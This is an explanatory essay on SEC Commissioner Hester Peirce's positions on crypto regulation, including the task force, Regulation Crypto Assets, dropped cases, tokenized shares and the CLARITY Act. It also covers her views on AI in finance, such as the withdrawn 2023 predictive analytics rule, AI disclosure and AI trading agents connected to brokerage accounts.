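The SEC launched its Crypto Task Force on 21 January 2025, the day after Trump's inauguration. Peirce's early plan for it covered the legal status of different tokens, easier ways to register token sales, and rules for brokers holding crypto, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *The SEC's Crypto Task Force Maps Its Journey*. On 21 February she published a long list of questions and invited answers from anyone, "including from skeptics", as Free Writings & Perspectives' *SEC Crypto Task Force Seeks Input on Regulatory Framework* (2025) reported. A series of public roundtables followed.

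Over the next few months, SEC staff said that meme coins (tokens based on jokes or celebrities), some dollar-backed stablecoins, and common forms of mining and staking generally fell outside securities law. These staff opinions were not binding. On 17 March 2026 the full commission issued an interpretation of the Howey test for crypto, as noted in Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Proposes Regulation Crypto Assets Creating Tailored Crypto Offering Exemptions* (2026). The interpretation sorted crypto assets into five categories and described when an investment contract begins and ends, according to Quinn Emanuel's *SEC Proposes Regulation Crypto Assets* (2026).

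On 18 August 2026, the commission proposed Regulation Crypto Assets, the closest equivalent to her safe harbor. The proposal drew on the answers to her 2025 questions, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses Proposed SEC Regulation Crypto Assets* (2026). In *SEC Chair Atkins on Regulation Crypto Assets*, Atkins called it "a fulfillment of her original idea". Peirce titled her statement "Filling the Regulatory Tank", which was a reply to her 2020 speech, according to Charltons Quantum (2026).

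The two plans differ in important ways:

| | Peirce's 2021 draft | Regulation Crypto Assets |
|---|---|---|
| Time allowed | Three years | Four years for start-ups |
| Limit on money raised | None | $5 million over the four years, or up to $75 million a year under a second exemption |
| Audited accounts | Not required | Required above certain amounts in the second exemption |
| How a token leaves securities law | The network is decentralised or functional | The issuer certifies that it has finished or permanently stopped the work it promised |

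The new exit test is easier to apply because it compares a company's conduct with its promises instead of measuring decentralisation. But a company that gives up on its project could apparently pass it too. The proposal would also override state registration requirements for these offerings. It was still only a proposal when Croke Fairchild's *SEC Proposes "Regulation Crypto Assets"* (2026) described it on 21 August, and when Peirce left. She had asked for years for rules instead of lawsuits, but her task force mostly produced guidance that a later commission could withdraw.

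### The dropped cases

The SEC dropped its suit against Coinbase in February 2025 and those against the exchanges Kraken and Binance by the end of May. It said that dismissing the Coinbase case would help it reform its approach to crypto, and that it had not reassessed the merits. Peirce had one vote on the commission, which made these decisions. Crenshaw dissented from a settlement with Ripple that May and accused her colleagues of dismantling the crypto enforcement programme.

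*The S.E.C. Was Tough on Crypto*, a New York Times investigation published in December 2025, found that the agency had eased off in more than 60 percent of the crypto cases it inherited, by dropping them, pausing them or reducing penalties. Several of the firms that benefited had business ties to the Trump family, the Times reported. The family launched a crypto company, World Liberty Financial, in September 2024, and a Trump meme coin went on sale three days before the inauguration. The crypto entrepreneur Justin Sun invested $75 million in World Liberty's tokens, and in February 2025 the SEC asked a court to pause its fraud case against him. The Times found no evidence that Trump had told the agency to spare particular firms.

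Peirce had opposed this kind of case, and sometimes these very cases, since long before the family had any crypto business, so her record is enough to explain her votes. That doesn't clear the administration, because a president who chooses regulators and profits from what they regulate has a conflict of interest even if he never contacts them. The fraud cases are harder to reconcile with Peirce's position than the registration cases, because she had always said that laws against fraud should apply to crypto. In March 2026 she told an audience of compliance lawyers that the friendlier SEC was not giving anyone a pass, according to Katten's *SEC Commissioner Peirce Addresses Industry* (2026).

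### Tokenized shares and the innovation exemption

A tokenized share is an ordinary share whose ownership is recorded as a token on a blockchain. The SEC Investor Advisory Committee, which the Dodd-Frank Act created, named faster settlement as a likely benefit, since US share trades now take a day to settle. In December 2025 SEC staff had already cleared a cautious pilot of the idea by the Depository Trust Company, which holds most American shares in custody, and stock exchanges wrote rules to fit it, as a filing on Bureauify shows.

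Atkins wanted to go further, with an "innovation exemption" for businesses that did not fit existing rules. *Tokenization Is Not Crypto* (2026), a fact sheet from Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation, argued that this contradicted the SEC's insistence that a share is the same security in any format. In March 2026 the advisory committee recommended relief from one rule at a time, and Peirce replied that staff were drafting something "narrower", according to The Block's *SEC working on 'narrower' exemption for tokenized securities* (2026). The Defiant's *SEC Commissioner Peirce Clarifies Scope of Proposed Innovation Exemption* reported that in May she complained of "hyperbole" and said the exemption would exclude synthetic tokens, which track a share's price without conferring ownership.

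The commission issued the exemption on 17 September 2026, for five years. It lets certain platforms trade tokenized versions of listed shares without registering as exchanges, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Issues Innovation Exemption for On-Chain Trading of Tokenized NMS Stocks* (2026). The platforms may use automated market makers, programs that set prices based on the assets in a pool. In one common design, the quantities of the two assets must always multiply to the same number. If a pool holds 1,000 shares and $100,000 in stablecoins, the starting price is $100. A customer who buys ten shares leaves 990, so the pool must then hold about $101,010, and the customer pays roughly $101 a share. Nobody posts a bid or an offer, so rules about honouring the best posted price make little sense. Those rules also protect customers, however, and here only other traders seeking a profit move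 the pool's price back towards the stock exchange's.

Among other conditions, the order requires that token holders get the same votes and dividends as other shareholders, bars platforms from lending customers money to trade, and limits how many shares can trade this way. If an outside firm tokenizes a company's shares, the company must get notice and a chance to object. SIFMA, whose members include brokers that would compete with the new platforms, raised concerns about issuers' consent, volume limits and oversight in *SEC Innovation Exemption for Tokenized NMS Stocks and Distributed Ledger Trading Venues* (2026). The first platform gave notice on 4 October, two days after Peirce left, according to *Plan B Is Already Operational* (crypto research regulation lab, 2026).

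### The CLARITY Act

Only Congress can make these changes hard to undo. The CLARITY Act, which passed the House in July 2025, would split crypto oversight between the SEC and the much smaller CFTC, with the CFTC getting most of it. NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026) reported that critics saw this as the industry's way of escaping scrutiny. CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026) reported that the bill failed to get the sixty votes it needed to advance on 15 September 2026, with Democrats and a handful of Republicans opposed. CryptoDesk's *CLARITY Act Dies 49-50 in the Senate* (2026) and Daodu (2026), in *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over*, disagree about which side had 50 votes, but the bill was at least ten votes short either way.

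The bill expires on 3 January 2027 unless the Senate acts. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Daodu thought that a new Democratic version was more likely than passage before the deadline.

### Investor losses

Peirce's case for letting people buy crypto is partly moral. "People must decide for themselves, not look to Mama Government", she wrote in a statement quoted by GRIP's *SEC Commissioner Peirce outlines a new crypto regulatory regime*, and she added that they should not expect a bailout. She also made a practical case in the SEC's *Outdated*, a January 2023 speech two months after the exchange FTX collapsed, arguing that people who know a technology can fix its problems faster than a regulator can, and that rules should be a last resort.

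The critics' best example is FTX, whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, took about $8 billion of customers' money and is serving a 25-year sentence. Peirce's side can answer that theft was already illegal, that FTX's main exchange was in the Bahamas, and that the SEC's lawsuits had not stopped it. But FTX also owned LedgerX, a derivatives exchange registered with the CFTC. LedgerX had to keep customers' money separate, and that money was still there after the collapse. The comparison suggests that ordinary custody rules would have prevented most of the damage, but it is weaker evidence on whether every token should be registered as a security.

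Massad (2025), a former CFTC chair testifying to the Senate, blamed a gap in the law, saying that neither the SEC nor the CFTC oversees direct trading in tokens that are not securities, and that the industry exploited this by arguing that its tokens were not securities. Like Peirce, he thinks the existing division of powers works badly. He wanted the two agencies to fill the gap together, while she was more willing to leave parts of it to private solutions.

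Many people have lost money on crypto even without fraud. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements estimated in 2022 that about three-quarters of people who used crypto trading apps had probably lost money on bitcoin, many of them after buying when prices were high. Those who held on until 2024 mostly recovered their losses. Peirce would consider both outcomes the buyers' own business. Disclosure would not have changed them much, because bitcoin has no issuer to make disclosures.

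## Artificial intelligence in finance

Peirce set out her views on AI most fully in a dissent from a proposal that the SEC later abandoned. On 26 July 2023 the commission proposed rules on conflicts of interest for broker-dealers and investment advisers that use predictive data analytics, software that uses patterns in past data to predict what people or markets will do. The vote was three to two, according to ICI, the fund industry's trade association. Peirce and Uyeda voted no.

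### The 2023 data analytics proposal

Financial firms had conflicts of interest long before AI. A broker who earns a commission on every trade makes more money when customers trade often, and a firm that sells its own funds has a reason to favour them over cheaper ones. In *Conflicts of Interest Associated With the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2023), the SEC argued that new technology could spread the harm from such conflicts faster and to more people.

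The rules applied to "covered technology", meaning any function, algorithm, model or similar process that "optimizes for, predicts, guides, forecasts, or directs investment-related behaviors or outcomes". A firm that used such technology in dealing with investors would have to find every way the technology took the firm's interests into account and decide whether any of these put the firm ahead of the investor. If one did, the firm would have to eliminate the conflict or neutralise its effect, and telling customers about it would not be enough. The firm would have to write detailed procedures, review them at least once a year and keep records.

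Suppose a trading app sends each of its 5 million users one message a day. A list of the day's biggest price swings leads 4 percent of them to trade, and the app earns $1 on each trade, or $200,000 a day. A reminder to pay into a retirement fund gets a response from 10 percent, but the app earns only 5 cents each time, or $25,000 a day. An algorithm set to maximise revenue will send the list, even if most of the extra trades lose money for the users. It can also learn which colour, sound or time of day works best on each person. This can happen without anyone at the company intending harm. Under the proposal, the company could eliminate the conflict by taking revenue out of the algorithm's goal, or neutralise it by giving users' interests so much weight that revenue no longer decided which message they got.

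Gensler gave a personal example in his *Statement on Conflicts of Interest Related to Uses of Predictive Data Analytics*. His mother dressed him in green and his identical twin in red, and he thought he might now respond badly to green prompts. If an app worked that out and changed the colour, he asked, would it be for his benefit or the firm's? Brokers and advisers already had to put customers first when they gave advice or recommendations, and Gensler wanted the same protection for prompts that might count as neither. SEC staff had recommended looking at the subject after small investors, many using trading apps, helped drive up GameStop's share price in January 2021.

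Such prompts can change behaviour. *Digital Engagement Practices in Retail Investing* (Ontario Securities Commission, 2022) described an experiment in which people traded with imaginary money. Those who earned points of negligible value for trading made 39 percent more trades than the control group. A list of the most-traded shares increased trading in those shares by 14 percent. The experiment did not measure how often companies use such prompts against their customers' interests.

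### Spreadsheets and calculators

In her dissent, *Through the Looking Glass*, Peirce accused the SEC of hostility to technology. The commission described its rule as technology-neutral, but she disagreed because it required a special and burdensome review for certain tools. She also thought its definition of those tools was far too broad. The commission had acknowledged that the definition would cover a spreadsheet that used past market returns to suggest a mix of investments. In his *Statement on the Proposals*, Uyeda added that a desktop calculator might qualify, and perhaps even an abacus.

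Supporters could answer that a broad definition makes a rule neutral, since a firm can use a spreadsheet to favour itself as easily as a neural network. The SEC would also have let firms with simple tools do a simple check, such as whether a spreadsheet gave extra weight to options that earned the firm more. Peirce anticipated part of this answer when she asked, in one of the ten questions at the end of her dissent, whether the rule was neutral only because it covered so much.

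Even so, investors would seem to gain little from a firm documenting that its calculator has no conflicts of interest. A narrower definition would have solved that problem, so the objection is much stronger against the proposal's wording than against any rule on app prompts.

### Whether disclosure works

The SEC's rejection of disclosure troubled Peirce most. American securities law assumes that investors "can think for themselves", she wrote, but the commission was treating them as "powerless pawns" of clever software. She pointed to a footnote on research linking people's attitudes to risk with their sex, age, height and parents' education, and asked whether the SEC would next make investment decisions for people it considered incapable.

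Peirce's account of the proposal was harsher than the SEC's text. The commission's reasons for not relying on a single statement at the start of the customer relationship were partly practical. Software may adjust to each customer after every interaction, so such a statement would be either too long to read or too vague to help. Peirce also wrote that a firm would have to remove any conflict of interest it found, but the proposal required this only where the conflict put the firm's interest ahead of the investor's.

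The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee considered a middle position in a draft recommendation for its December 2023 meeting. The draft said that disclosure might be adequate for simpler tools that people can understand, and that existing rules already let a broker limit its sales to its own group's funds if it fully discloses this. But it also said that "deeply complex and opaque artificial intelligence algorithms cannot be fully and fairly disclosed". The committee later cut the whole passage. In March 2024, Peirce quoted it and asked why the new draft had dropped the emphasis on disclosure. The passage supports her case for relying on disclosure with simple tools such as spreadsheets, but undercuts it for the complex systems that worried Gensler most.

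An app could still disclose its basic incentive in one sentence, such as "we earn more when you trade more", but that might not be enough. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people guess the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers, some of whom earned more if the guesses were high. When those advisers had to disclose their incentive, they exaggerated more, and the guessers did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. Disclosure may not make an app exaggerate more, since software has no conscience to ease, but users would probably still not discount its advice enough.

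In *The SEC's data analytics rule and the "Netflix problem" in securities regulation*, the law professor James Tierney (2023) defended the SEC's move away from disclosure. He compared trading apps with Netflix, whose algorithm learns what keeps each viewer watching. He argued that because customers cannot see how such a system works or reliably resist it, competition and reputation are unlikely to protect them. Peirce's side can reply that some customers would knowingly accept an app with a conflict of interest because it is free, and that the proposal would have taken that choice away.

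### Whether existing duties were enough

Peirce thought the SEC already had the powers it needed. Investment advisers had a duty to their clients, and since 2020 Regulation Best Interest has required broker-dealers to act in a retail customer's best interest when they recommend an investment. She suggested guidance or a public roundtable on AI instead of a new rule.

A June 2022 case supports Peirce's position on advisers, because the SEC needed no AI rule to bring it. Charles Schwab paid $187 million to settle charges that it had misled clients of its automated investment service about the cash in their portfolios. Schwab's bank made money by lending out that cash. But under existing law, Schwab could have kept a similar arrangement if it had disclosed it properly. The test under the 2023 proposal would have been whether the algorithm put Schwab's interests ahead of its clients'.

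Her argument is weaker for brokers. Regulation Best Interest covers recommendations, and a list of the day's biggest price swings may not count as a recommendation. Tierney called this a major gap. Peirce seems to have noticed it too, because she also asked whether the proposal was a "backdoor attempt to expand Regulation Best Interest", which implies that the regulation did not already cover these interactions. Uyeda wrote that if there was a gap, the commission should have narrowed its proposal to fill it. A narrower rule of this kind would have met several of the dissenters' objections and kept most of what Gensler wanted for app users.

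Massachusetts relied partly on its own stricter rule when it accused the trading app Robinhood of using game-like features to encourage trading. Robinhood paid $7.5 million in January 2024 to settle that case and another over a data breach.

### The cost of testing

Peirce expected the proposal to hurt small firms most, as she had predicted Dodd-Frank would. She cited the SEC's estimate that a firm with simple technology would need 25 hours of work at first and 12.5 hours a year afterwards, while a firm with complex technology would need 350 hours (about nine weeks of one employee's time) and then 175 hours a year. She found these estimates hard to reconcile with what the SEC expected firms to do, which included examining how a tool had behaved in the past, how it might behave once in use, and what other uses the firm could reasonably foresee.

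The rules would be hardest to apply to complex models. The SEC acknowledged that one conflicted factor among thousands might tip a result in the firm's favour and that only testing might reveal it. Peirce asked how a firm could ever be confident that it had tested enough. If a firm could not identify all the conflicts in a "black box" model, it would probably have to modify the model or stop using it. The SEC also accepted that some firms might give up automated advice because of the cost and that the rules "could" make it harder for small firms to compete, and Peirce asked why it had not written "would".

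A firm can test a model without understanding how it works. The trading app in the example could set its revenue per trade to zero in a copy of the system and see whether users get different messages. If they do, revenue is affecting the choice of message. The software's supplier could run such tests once for hundreds of small customers, which would cut the cost. But the test would miss a bias that the model had picked up from its training data, such as from years of sales messages written to increase trading. Peirce was therefore right that firms could not prove the absence of every conflict, although a rule could have required reasonable testing instead. The hour estimates are still forecasts because no firm ever had to comply.

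### The withdrawal

The commission never voted on a final rule. Its mid-2024 agenda listed a revised proposal, but it had not published one when Gensler left in January 2025. On 12 June 2025, under Atkins, the SEC withdrew the original proposal and thirteen others from the Gensler years. In its notice, *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025), the commission said it did not intend to issue final rules on any of them and would publish a new proposal if it returned to the subject.

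The notice contained no reason specific to AI. In *One Fell Swoop*, the law firm Carlton Fields linked the withdrawals to the Trump administration's overhaul of regulation and to Atkins's promise to return rulemaking to "regular order". Peirce got the result she wanted, but the commission did not formally adopt her arguments.

### Acting before or after harm

In an April 2024 speech, which she quoted two months later in *Protecting and Respecting Investors*, Peirce suggested that the SEC treat AI much as it had treated the internet in the 1990s. She said the agency should answer promptly and "without prejudice or hostility" when firms asked how existing law applied to a particular use of AI. In June she told the Investor Advisory Committee that the SEC should be open to granting exemptions and should not write a rule before it had carefully identified a problem.

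The SEC's response to the internet only partly supports Peirce's approach. In 1995 the agency issued guidance on delivering documents electronically, much as she recommends for AI. In 1998, however, it adopted Regulation ATS, a detailed set of rules for electronic trading systems that competed with the exchanges. By then it knew what those systems did, so the history supports her preference for waiting to write rules, but not for relying on guidance alone.

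She repeated her position at an SEC roundtable in March 2025. In *Artificial Fears and Human Intelligence*, she accepted that AI could pose risks to investors and markets and that the SEC might have a role in dealing with them. But she warned it not to "get lost in artificial fears" and blamed the 2023 proposal on sensationalism. She also asked how regulators could avoid basing their rules on the worst misuses.

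Later events partly support her view. The 2023 proposal was mainly about the systems that firms use to influence their customers, and within three years members of Congress were also asking about AI agents that customers connect to their own accounts. But harm from the trading app in the example might never be discovered, because each user would lose only a little and none could see what the algorithm was optimizing for. If the SEC waits for an identified problem before acting, it needs a way to find one. The records that the 2023 proposal would have required firms to keep could have helped, but the commission abandoned that requirement along with the rest of the proposal.

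Peirce is generally optimistic about AI. At a February 2026 conference, she predicted that it would make personal advice and tailored portfolios easier to provide, and she did not expect it to displace everyone in the industry (ICI, 2026). In March she said it could help the SEC "do more with less" by making its examinations of firms more comprehensive and finding problems faster, Katten reported. The agency had created a task force in August 2025 to develop AI tools for its own work, according to Goodwin's *SEC Chairman Atkins on AI* (2026). Such tools generally work better with more data, which may conflict with Peirce's objections to bulk collection of financial records.

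All of these remarks are about investors, financial markets and the agencies and firms that serve them.

### What companies should disclose about AI

In December 2025, the Investor Advisory Committee considered what public companies should tell shareholders about their use of AI. Its draft recommendation described current disclosures as "uneven and inconsistent". In her speech to the committee, *Iceboxes And Soapboxes* (Peirce, 2025), Peirce asked why that was a problem. She argued that a newly listed company with a handful of employees uses AI differently from a global one with thousands, so their disclosures should differ.

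The draft asked companies to disclose any board oversight of AI, and Peirce also feared this would push them to set up oversight they did not need. Only one of the draft's three parts was limited to material information, and she argued that the SEC has no authority to require companies to disclose immaterial information unless Congress tells it to. She saw no reason for the SEC to define AI when companies could do so themselves.

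She had taken the same position on climate disclosure, and Gensler's reply about comparability applies to AI too. If a company does not mention AI, investors also cannot tell whether it makes little use of it or has chosen not to discuss it. The committee adopted the recommendation that afternoon by 14 votes to 2, with two abstentions, according to the SEC's *Minutes of the Meeting on December 4, 2025* (2025). Its recommendations do not bind the commission.

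### AI agents with brokerage accounts

An AI agent is a system that takes actions for its user, such as placing trades. In the Barefoot Innovation Podcast episode *Hester M. Peirce, Commissioner, U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC)* (2025), Peirce talked about agents when asked what worried her most about new technology. She said someone has to take responsibility for what agents do, and that regulators would have trouble working out "where does the machine end and the human decision-making begin". She thought a financial firm should answer for its agent as it would for an outside contractor, and that individual investors should have some sense of what they were sending their agents to do. Katten reported that in March 2026 she again said firms were responsible for their agents.

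On 23 June 2026 seven House Democrats, including Bill Foster and Brad Sherman, wrote to Atkins about a case that this principle does not settle. According to the letter (Office of Rep. Foster, 2026), brokerages had begun to let customers connect AI agents made by other companies to their accounts. In their disclaimers, the brokerages stated that they did not control, supervise, monitor, recommend or audit the agents. The representatives asked thirteen questions, requested answers by 31 July and sent Peirce a copy of the letter.

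A customer might tell an AI agent to protect her from large losses, and the agent might then read a false rumour and sell all her shares at the lowest price of the day. In that case, the customer chose the agent and gave the instruction, an AI company built the agent, and the broker carried out the order. Peirce's rule for firms does not clearly apply, because the agent was working for the customer. Her view that people should make their own decisions suggests that the customer bears the loss, but the customer cannot inspect the agent any better than the broker can. The broker controls the connection to the account and could limit the size of orders or require the customer to approve them. The representatives asked whether the SEC had required or recommended such safeguards.

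Under existing law, anyone in the business of giving paid advice about securities can count as an investment adviser, so an AI company whose agent gives customers personal investment advice might already have to register. The definition fits less well if the agent only carries out instructions. The representatives urged the SEC to revisit the issues in the 2023 proposal, but that proposal covered technology used by broker-dealers and advisers, and might not have covered an agent that a customer got elsewhere. To cover such agents, the SEC would probably need a different rule or new powers from Congress.

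The representatives also warned of herding in their letter. If many agents learn from similar data, they may all sell at once and deepen a fall in prices. Trading pauses introduced after the 2010 flash crash would interrupt such a fall whether people or software caused it, though they would not undo trades already made. The representatives cited no case of agents causing such harm. Peirce would take that as a reason to study the problem first, while the representatives wanted safeguards before agents spread to options, futures and other products.

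According to *SEC And AI* (Alois, 2026), the SEC scheduled a roundtable on how market participants use AI and on its risks and costs. The date was set for 9 November 2026, five weeks after Peirce left. The announcement used the term "super intelligence", Trump's new name for AI.
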